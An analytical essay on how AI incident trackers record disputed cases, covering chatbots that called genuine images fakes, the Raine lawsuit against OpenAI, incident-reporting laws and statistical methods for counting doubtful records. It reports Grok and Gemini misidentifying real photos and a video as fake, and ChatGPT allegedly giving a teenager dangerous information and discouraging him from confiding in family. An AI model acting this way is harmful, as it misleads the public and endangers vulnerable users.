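Two records in the AI Incident Database concern chatbots that cast doubt on genuine images. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* (2026), Gemini and Grok identified a photograph of graves dug for the children killed in Minab as disaster imagery from Turkey or Indonesia. Researchers confirmed the location from satellite images. In AI Incident Database's *Incident 1495* (2026), Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video of himself in a café to counter rumours that he was dead, and Grok reportedly told users that it was a deepfake. Reuters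 verified the video's location and date.

The AI systems here are the judges, and outsiders can establish nearly everything about them, because the chatbots gave their answers to the public. What remains unclear is how much harm the answers did. A comparable error over a photograph of a starving child in Gaza had a visible effect. Grok placed it in Yemen in 2016, and internet users then accused Libération, the French newspaper that had published it, of manipulation, according to Arab News' *Grok, is that Gaza?*

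OECD's *Suspected AI-Generated Video of Israeli PM Netanyahu Sparks Misinformation Concerns* (2026) describes the café video, which was real, as a suspected deepfake, citing a content creator who had pointed to visual anomalies. The models labelled the entry an AI hazard because the video could mislead viewers. A researcher who combined the two trackers would find the same video listed once as possibly AI-generated and once as harmed by AI.

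False claims of fakery can be deliberate. Liars benefit from public awareness of deepfakes, for example when a politician dismisses a true recording as AI, and legal scholars call this benefit the "liar's dividend". WITNESS describes a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana who claimed that an authentic recording of his own campaign speech was doctored. Experts from its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force judged the recording genuine but found this hard to demonstrate, because an expert may be able to point to traces of manipulation in a fake but can only report finding none in a real recording.

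In *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling true stories misinformation. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who saw reports of real political scandals followed by an invented response from the politician. The false claim won the politician more support than staying silent or apologising when participants read about the scandal in text, but it had little effect when they saw the scandal on video.

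The finding about video may not hold up. The experiments predate the newest video generators, and Wojciak and anlen report that doubt about authentic footage is growing quickly. The experiments also measured the effect on voters, not editors. A tracker that records allegations is especially vulnerable here, because "this video is AI" is itself an allegation of AI involvement. A record created on the Ghanaian candidate's word alone would have lent his excuse some authority. Editors can avoid this by recording who says a file is fake and what that person stands to gain.

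### Deaths after conversations with a chatbot

In lawsuits over deaths, the defendant usually doesn't dispute that the person used the chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192* (2025), transcripts reportedly show the chatbot offering sympathy, but it also allegedly gave him dangerous information and at times discouraged him from confiding in his family. The parents allege that OpenAI's design choices fostered dependency and that its safeguards failed.

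OpenAI responded in court that a full reading of the chats shows that the teenager's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company's two main grounds were that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about having recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he started using it.

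The two sides are partly answering different questions. OpenAI cites his earlier risk, which bears on whether he might have died without ChatGPT, while his parents criticise the design, which bears on whether he would have lived if the company had built ChatGPT differently. Both could be right. Either side can also cite the 100 referrals, as evidence that a safeguard worked as designed or that the system repeatedly detected the danger but continued the conversation.

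Both sides have much of the evidence. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) states that the complaint quoted selected portions of the chats and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. A December 2025 update adds that the family chose to keep only some of them sealed and that the court would decide what becomes public. OpenAI has since reported that a California court has combined similar cases into one proceeding and that lawyers intended to file more. Because the transcripts may become public, a tracker has good reason to keep the case open.

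The records handle the dispute unevenly. The AI Incident Database tags Incident 1192 "Responded" and includes OpenAI's post among its eight reports. But the tag does not show what the response was, the description does not mention it, and the post does not contain OpenAI's denial, which is in the court filing. The OECD monitor has at least two entries on the death. OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025) includes the denial in its summary. Five months later, OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026), about a campaign for new laws, omitted the denial and stated in its explanation that using ChatGPT "directly led" to the suicide. Neither entry mentions a court finding to that effect.

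Editors can at least choose verbs that match the claim. Among the records Atherton listed in August, Incident 1535 refers only to conversations "preceding" a woman's suicide, while Incident 1569 alleges that GPT-4o "reinforced" a man's delusions, a causal claim.

### What complete logs would leave open

If the court released every message between Adam Raine and ChatGPT, readers would learn what he wrote, what the system answered and when its safeguards responded. They would still not know what he would have done without the program, so they could not answer the AI Incident Database's but-for question.

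The result of the test also depends on what "without the system" means. It could mean no chatbot at all, a chatbot that ended such conversations, or a search engine, and an editor might reasonably answer "probably not" for one and "probably" for another. Earlier risk factors do not settle the question, because they make it more likely both that the person would have died anyway and that the person was vulnerable to a bad answer.

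Statistics could show signs of harm across a group of chatbot users, such as a higher death rate than among people at similar risk who did not use one. The ratio between the two rates is the relative risk, RR, and the share of deaths among users that would not otherwise have happened is (RR − 1) / RR. With a relative risk of 1.2, that share is one death in six, and nobody could tell which. A chatbot probably caused a particular user's death only if the share is above one half, which requires a relative risk above 2. The calculation assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike, but people who confide in a chatbot may be lonelier to begin with. If chatbots also prevent some deaths, the calculation undercounts the deaths they cause, because the rates reflect only the net effect.

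The companies hold the data for such a study. Atherton cites OpenAI's own analysis, which estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Connecting messages to deaths would also require medical or official records. Even a good study would not resolve an individual case, but it would help an editor judge whether a claim is plausible.

For this reason, "cannot be known" belongs mainly in the field for whether AI made a difference. A court may still rule on the Raine case, and a tracker should record the ruling but attribute the finding to the court, because the court would be deciding which account is more convincing under the law.

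### Weighing denials and admissions

When the evidence is private, outsiders rely largely on statements from the parties, most of whom have an interest in what people believe. The strongest statements are admissions against the speaker's interest. The lawyer in Prososki knew whether he had used AI and risked his career by admitting that he had, so his word settles that question.

Admitting that AI was involved does not always hurt the speaker, since blaming software can be more comfortable than blaming oneself. An official who says that Maven chose the school moves responsibility away from the people who approved the target, while one who says that analysts failed protects the programme. The commander of the campaign against Iran had a reason to make AI tools sound impressive when he praised them, but he was in a position to know that his staff used them.

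A company's admission that AI caused an incident deserves less trust than its admission that it used AI. The company knows whether its engineers ran a tool, but its view of what would have happened without the tool is an opinion, even if the company has better information than anyone else.

A denial is also stronger evidence if the speaker would know the truth, and stronger still if it gives details that others can check. Amazon's statement that misconfigured access controls caused the outage is stronger evidence than a flat "no" because a postmortem could contradict it. OpenAI's claim about the 100 referrals could likewise be checked against the transcripts. The Ghanaian candidate gave no details that others could check.

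US courts are working on a similar problem. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta have warned about AI-made evidence as judges consider new rules, although few cases have come up. Under one draft, Rule 901(c), a party who calls an item an AI fake would first have to give the judge enough evidence for a jury reasonably to agree. Only then would the other side have to prove that the item is more likely than not genuine. Trackers could borrow the first step by recording an unsupported claim of fakery in the notes without changing the record's main code.

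### What new reporting duties will make public

New laws require some companies to report AI incidents to governments, which could turn some private evidence into official findings. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. Companies with the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours.

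These reports are unlikely to help trackers much. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report an incident only once they have established a link between it and their system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A company that believes its system made no difference may therefore never file, and authorities keep the reports they do receive largely confidential. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not have covered a case like Minab even if it had happened in Europe.

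California exempts the reports from its public records law. Starting in 2027, the emergency services office will instead publish a yearly summary without names. The summary could show how many serious cases the public trackers have missed, but editors could not match it to individual records. The law is also written for disasters. Its threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, and the other kinds of critical incident involve stolen models or systems that escape control. A single death after conversations with a chatbot would probably not qualify.

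Lawsuits will probably remain the more productive source for trackers, since they can force a company to hand over logs and sometimes make them public. That is no longer possible in State v. Smith, where the court has already ruled and even the lawyer cannot explain the citations. A tracker may list the question of AI use in that case as pending, but the evidence to settle it probably does not exist.

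## What disputed cases do to incident counts

State v. Smith may never be resolved, and anyone who adds up a tracker's records has to decide whether to count it as an incident. Leaving out doubtful cases misses the real ones, but including them counts the false ones too. For a single year, a total that includes all the doubtful cases is closer to the truth than one that includes none if more than half of them are real. Neither AI tracker publishes the share that are real. Trends are harder to judge because that share may change from one year to the next.

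### A worked example

Suppose a tracker adds 60 clear and 40 disputed cases in its first year, then 90 clear and 110 disputed cases in its second.

| What counts | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases only | 60 | 90 | +50% |
| All cases | 100 | 200 | +100% |
| Year one's disputed cases are all real, year two's all false | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| Year one's disputed cases are all false, year two's all real | 60 | 200 | +233% |

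The last two rows are the bounds. If nothing is known about a tracker's disputed cases, the true change could be anywhere from a 10% fall to a 233% rise.

Both extremes need the disputed cases to change character completely within a year. If the same share *p* of them is real in both years, the growth is

(90 + 110*p*) / (60 + 40*p*) − 1

which is 50% when *p* is 0, 81% when it is one half and 100% when it is 1. For the true number to have fallen, more than three-quarters of year one's disputed cases would have to be real, and fewer than one in eleven of year two's. The tracker could therefore say with some confidence that incidents rose, but not by how much.

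The first two rows differ only because disputed cases grew from 40% of the records to 55%. If there had been 60 disputed cases in year two instead of 110, both methods would show a rise of 50%. Disputed cases have little effect on a trend when their share of the records is stable, even if they make every yearly total wrong.

Grading the disputed cases can narrow the range. The next table sorts them into three of Airwars's grades and gives each grade an invented weight, which is the share of its cases that turn out to be real.

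| Grade | Weight | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.8 | 20 | 30 |
| Contested | 0.5 | 10 | 30 |
| Weak | 0.2 | 10 | 50 |

The 40 disputed cases in year one now count as 23, and the 110 in year two count as 49. Adding the clear cases gives totals of 83 and 139, a rise of 67%. A tracker that ignored the grades and applied year one's average weight to the disputed cases in both years would report a rise of 85%. The graded figure is lower because most of the new disputed cases are weak.

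Changing the weights does not change the answer much. Lower weights (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) give 61%, and higher weights (0.9, 0.6 and 0.4) give 76%. But all these figures depend on a weak case in year two being as likely to be real as one in year one, which would not be true if a new editor applied the grade more loosely.

A tracker could estimate the weights by sampling old weak records and checking how many later gained supporting evidence. The sample would cover only cases that somebody eventually settled, so the weights for unverifiable cases would remain guesses.

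### What a strict rule removes

Uppsala's conflict dataset normally requires a named perpetrator and at least one death, while ACLED requires neither. *In Data We Trust?* (2012), by the political scientist Kristine Eck, compares their records for Africa from 1997 to 2010.

| Country | ACLED events | Uppsala events |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 798 | 2,371 |
| South Africa | 859 | 13 |
| Zimbabwe | 3,399 | 40 |
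| All countries | 34,742 | 11,418 |

Uppsala recorded half as many battles involving a state as ACLED, but only 17% as many attacks on civilians. Eck attributes the second gap mainly to Uppsala's requirement that the attacker be identifiable and ACLED's broad definition of violence against civilians. About a fifth of ACLED's violent events had no named actor.

South Africa comes closest to isolating the effect of requiring identified parties. Removing events with unidentified parties cuts ACLED's total there from 859 to 92. The violence in the 767 excluded events may be quite certain, since only the perpetrator is unknown. An AI incident tracker that required a named operator would likewise exclude deepfake scams with unknown operators.

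The choice of rule also changes which country appears more violent. ACLED recorded about four times as many events in Zimbabwe as in Algeria, while Uppsala recorded nearly 60 times as many in Algeria as in Zimbabwe. The handling of doubtful reports does not explain the whole difference, because Uppsala also leaves out violence that killed nobody and the two projects count events differently. For example, ACLED turned a news report of fighting "over the past 3 weeks" into 21 events, one for each day, while Uppsala recorded a single event.

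Neither total is necessarily wrong. Öberg (2025), replying for Uppsala to a later comparison by ACLED's side, objects that the comparison treats four datasets as if they all aimed to measure political violence "very broadly defined". Uppsala researchers have a stake in this argument, but it also applies to the two AI trackers, whose definitions differ.

### Checking news against military records

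Comparing two datasets shows how much they differ, but not which is closer to the truth. Military records from Afghanistan, which WikiLeaks published, offered an outside check. *The higher the better?* (Weidmann, 2013) compared them with ACLED's news-based data for 2008 and 2009, counting only deadly clashes between insurgents and government or coalition forces. ACLED had 2,568 such events and the military had 3,559, so ACLED's total was 28% lower.

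Weidmann then divided the country into areas and the two years into periods, and checked whether both sources recorded any violence in the same area during the same period. The correlation was 0.68 for provinces and months, 0.29 for districts and weeks, and 0.15 for squares about 20 kilometres wide over three days. The news-based data showed roughly which provinces were violent and when, but it often failed to match the military's account of a given district and week. Totals from an AI tracker may likewise be usable for broad comparisons even if many individual records are wrong.

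A second study, Weidmann's *On the Accuracy of Media-based Conflict Event Data* (2015), compared the details of events that both sources had recorded and found that reports were less accurate when an event had few observers. According to Weidmann's summary on the politics site Good Authority, casualty figures agreed in about half of the 1,077 matched pairs of events, and the news did not systematically report more or fewer casualties than the military did. Errors that are not systematically high or low largely cancel out in a total. The summary also reports that the news placed only about half of the events within 15 kilometres of the location the military had logged, and that the error was larger farther from populated areas.

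This is fairly reassuring about events that reach the news, but it cannot show what happens to the rest. Uneven reporting can also look like a change in the world. Earlier research had linked mobile-phone coverage to more violence in Africa. Weidmann (2016), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, found that the link arose partly because violence was more likely to be reported where phones worked. If newspapers assign more reporters to AI, a tracker's count will similarly rise whether or not AI does more harm.

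### Disputed and unrecorded deaths in Syria

The UN's work on Syria separates the effect of disputed cases from the effect of missing ones. OHCHR's *Civilian deaths in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2023) combines eight lists of people killed between March 2011 and March 2021. Removing duplicates leaves 350,209 people with a full name, a date of death and a province of death.

Analysts counted a person as a civilian only if at least one list gave that status and none contradicted it. This produced 143,350 civilians and 138,975 non-civilians. The lists disagreed about another 44,768 people, and the status of 23,116 was unknown. The strict count left out both groups.

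OHCHR then estimated the full toll at 306,887 civilians, more than twice the strict count. The 95% credible interval runs from 281,443 to 337,971, so the true number has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model is right. OHCHR first applied imputation, which fills in a missing or contradictory status from what the records do contain. It then applied multiple systems estimation, which uses the overlap between lists to estimate how many deaths none of them recorded.

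A simple version of the second step needs only two lists. Suppose one list has 100 names, another has 80, and 40 names are on both. The first list includes half of the second list's names. If it also includes half of all deaths, there were about 200. The lists have 140 different names between them, so about 60 deaths are on neither. The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other. With more than two lists, analysts can allow for some of that dependence.

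The yearly figures allow a real version of the worked example:

| Civilian deaths | 2012 | 2013 | Change | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed civilians only | 31,075 | 25,920 | −17% | 143,350 |
| Adding everyone of disputed or unknown status | 46,415 | 43,534 | −6% | 211,234 |
| OHCHR's estimate | Extremely high | The peak | A rise | 306,887 |

The strict count wrongly shows a fall in incidents. Adding the doubtful cases brings the count closer to the estimated rise, but it still shows a fall. Reporting bounds would have been more honest but not very helpful, because they range from a 44% fall to a 40% rise.

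In Syria, then, leaving doubtful cases out distorted the count more than letting them in. If every doubtful person had been a civilian, the documented total would still be about 96,000 short of the estimate. Most of the gap therefore comes from deaths that the lists missed or recorded too incompletely to use. (OHCHR describes the whole difference of 163,537 as undocumented deaths, but its estimate also includes recorded people whose status it imputed.)

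The share of deaths missing from the records also varied. The provinces of Dar'a and Dayr al-Zawr had similar documented tolls, but the estimated toll for Dayr al-Zawr was much higher. The Islamic State group had besieged part of that province for years, which probably stopped people from keeping records. HRDAG, the non-profit group that did the statistical work, separately estimated 17,723 killings in Syrian detention, of which it could document 12,270, or 69%, compared with 47% for civilian deaths over the ten years.

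AI trackers would find this method hard to copy. They could match incidents between databases, though less precisely without victims' names. The larger obstacle is that both trackers rely heavily on the press, so a widely reported incident is likely to be in both and an unreported one in neither. The overlap would make coverage look more complete than it is, and the estimate would be too low.

### Trends in AI incident counts

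The OECD reports that its monitor recorded an average of 92 incidents a month in 2022 and 324 a month in 2025, an increase of about 250%. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives a similar average for 2025, about 330 a month. False claims alone are unlikely to explain a rise that large. Even if every 2022 entry were real, 72% of the 2025 entries would have to be false for the number of real incidents to have stayed the same.

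A change in how incidents were collected is a more likely source of error. The OECD replaced its classifier with language models in November 2024, between the two years in the comparison. Unless it also ran the new models on the older news, part of the rise may come from the switch. The monitor's developers have also found that incidents make up a stable share of the AI-related news events it detects. This is consistent with AI spreading and doing proportionally more harm, but also with the press writing more about AI.

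The AI Incident Database shows a smaller rise. RockCyber, a security firm's blog, cites the 2026 AI Index's count of 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. If all the 2024 incidents were real, 36% of the 2025 incidents would have to be false to erase the increase. That is plausible for a database of allegations, although the 2024 records presumably include false ones too. The same post attributes a dip in 2022 to limits on collection rather than a drop in incidents, so a graph that starts in 2022 will exaggerate the growth.

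AI use is often hard to confirm in the fastest-growing type of incident. According to TIME, reports of malicious actors using AI, mostly for scams and disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. If scam records are replacing cases with court findings or company admissions, the disputed share is growing, as in the worked example, and the strict and inclusive trends will diverge.

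Editors' research choices can also produce a cluster. Atherton explains that reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo led to a search back through the local press, which is why the 148 records added between May and July 2026 include a group from that country. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 records on political influence operations. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The search improved the database by filling an earlier gap in coverage, but a graph of incidents by country would show a sudden rise in deepfakes there.

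Atherton and McGregor warn that merging two entries for the same company can also change its incident count, even though nothing new has happened. They reject comparing companies' safety by incident counts without a measure of exposure, such as the number of users or miles driven. For example, a company with ten times as many users as another could have five times as many incidents and still be safer.

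The gap between the trackers is wider still for particular subjects. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched both for harm to workers and found 600 incidents in the OECD monitor but only 57 in the AI Incident Database. The comparison is not like for like:

| | OECD monitor | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Software tagged workers as affected | Keyword search, then a person's judgement |
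| Coverage | United States, January 2023 to August 2024 | All 721 incidents to August 2024 |
| Future threats | Included, 35% of the total | Excluded |
| Result | 600 | 57 |

Removing the future threats would leave about 390 OECD incidents, still nearly seven times the AI Incident Database figure. In that database, the keywords matched 126 incidents, and Ledford rejected more than half after reading the reports. Nobody checked the OECD's 600 incidents this way. The OECD's "workers" tag also covers people who build AI systems, and Ledford notes that events such as the Hollywood strikes attract heavy coverage regardless of how much harm AI did. A policymaker could quote either number in good faith, so the choice of tracker can affect the count more than how either one treats disputed cases.

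The OECD's own research compares each theme's share of coverage, which partly avoids the problem of rising volume. But a burst of doubtful stories about one theme makes every other theme appear to shrink.

### Whether coders would grade doubt alike

Grades can correct a count only if different editors would give the same record the same grade. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) gives the formula:

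κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect".

Suppose two editors sort 100 records into "well supported" and "doubtful". They agree that 50 are well supported and 30 are doubtful, but disagree on the other 20, with each editor calling a different 10 well supported. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each editor called 60 records well supported, so chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Kappa is 0.28 / 0.48, or 0.58, slightly below "substantial".

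Two editors can have a reasonable kappa and still report different totals. If the first editor had called all 20 of those records well supported and the second had called them all doubtful, kappa would be almost the same, at 0.60, but the first would count 70 well-supported incidents and the second only 50. If the second editor replaced the first from one year to the next, the number of well-supported incidents would appear to fall by 29% even if nothing in the world had changed. A tracker should therefore publish the full table of agreements and disagreements as well as the kappa.

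Kappa can also be low when one grade is rare. If one editor calls four of 100 records false, another calls three false, and only one record is called false by both, they agree on 95 records but kappa is 0.26.

Evidence from conflict data suggests that coding doubt is harder than it looks. Eck re-read the source text that coders had copied into the two datasets, covering one year in Algeria and one in Burundi.

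| | ACLED events with a problem | Uppsala events with a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria, 1997 | 60 of 116 (52%) | 6 of 128 (5%) |
| Burundi, 2000 | 126 of 496 (25%) | 3 of 188 (2%) |

The most common fault in ACLED's entries was a wrong code in the precision field, which is meant to record uncertainty about an event's location. Coders often marked a location as exact when the source placed the event only "near" a town, so having a field for uncertainty did not prevent overconfidence.

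Eck worked in the Uppsala department that produces the competing dataset, though she gave both datasets the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. ACLED's practice may also have changed since 2012. Eck compared entries with their sources rather than one coder with another, so her test gives error rates but no kappa. A kappa can be calculated from Weidmann's comparison of provinces and months in Afghanistan, where ACLED and the military agreed on 692 of 816 province-month combinations. The result is 0.68, but it measures agreement between two sources of information as much as between coders.

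Eck credits Uppsala's lower error rate largely to three rounds of checks, by the coder, the project leader and scripts that look for inconsistencies. The scripts usually find dozens of errors per country. An AI tracker could run similar scripts with little effort, for example to flag a record where the use of AI is marked as unknown but AI is also marked as having made a difference.

There is less evidence about human coders of AI incidents. Paeth and colleagues report that annotators using the CSET harm taxonomy, Georgetown University's scheme for classifying harm in the AI Incident Database, still disagreed after repeated work on definitions and examples. The paper gives no agreement figure, but it attributes the remaining disagreement partly to annotators' cultural and personal experiences. It also notes that intangible harm, such as damage to rights, is especially hard to confirm. Grades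 for whether harm happened would therefore probably vary more for a biased hiring tool than for a car crash.

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, two people and a language model labelled how organisations responded to incidents, using 32 subcategories. Kappa was 0.76 between the two people, 0.84 between the model and one of them, and 0.88 between the model and the other. Agreement between the two people fell to 0.17 for the conflict-of-interest protections subcategory.

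Such scores can overstate a model's accuracy when researchers test it on the same cases they used to refine its prompt. In another study, *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), two researchers marked which work tasks were involved in 100 incidents, with a kappa of 0.89. The model's first attempt scored 0.76 against their agreed answers. The researchers then refined the prompt and tested it on the same 100 incidents, and it scored 0.97. Some of that gain may be real, but some may come from fitting the prompt to those incidents, and only a fresh sample would show how much.

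Using several models does not remove the problem, because they can agree on the same mistake. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which tests a ranking of security risks, categorized 6,639 incidents by a vote of three language models. It warns that its counts for harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, which come from 342 news-style summaries, rest on weaker measurement than its security counts.

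These studies asked models to classify the incident a report described, but not to judge the quality of its evidence. A better test would have editors and models grade the evidence in early reports on cases whose facts later became known, such as reports on Prososki v. Regan from before the lawyer's admission, and compare those grades with what happened. The cases used to test models would have to be newer than their training data, or the models might have memorized the outcomes.
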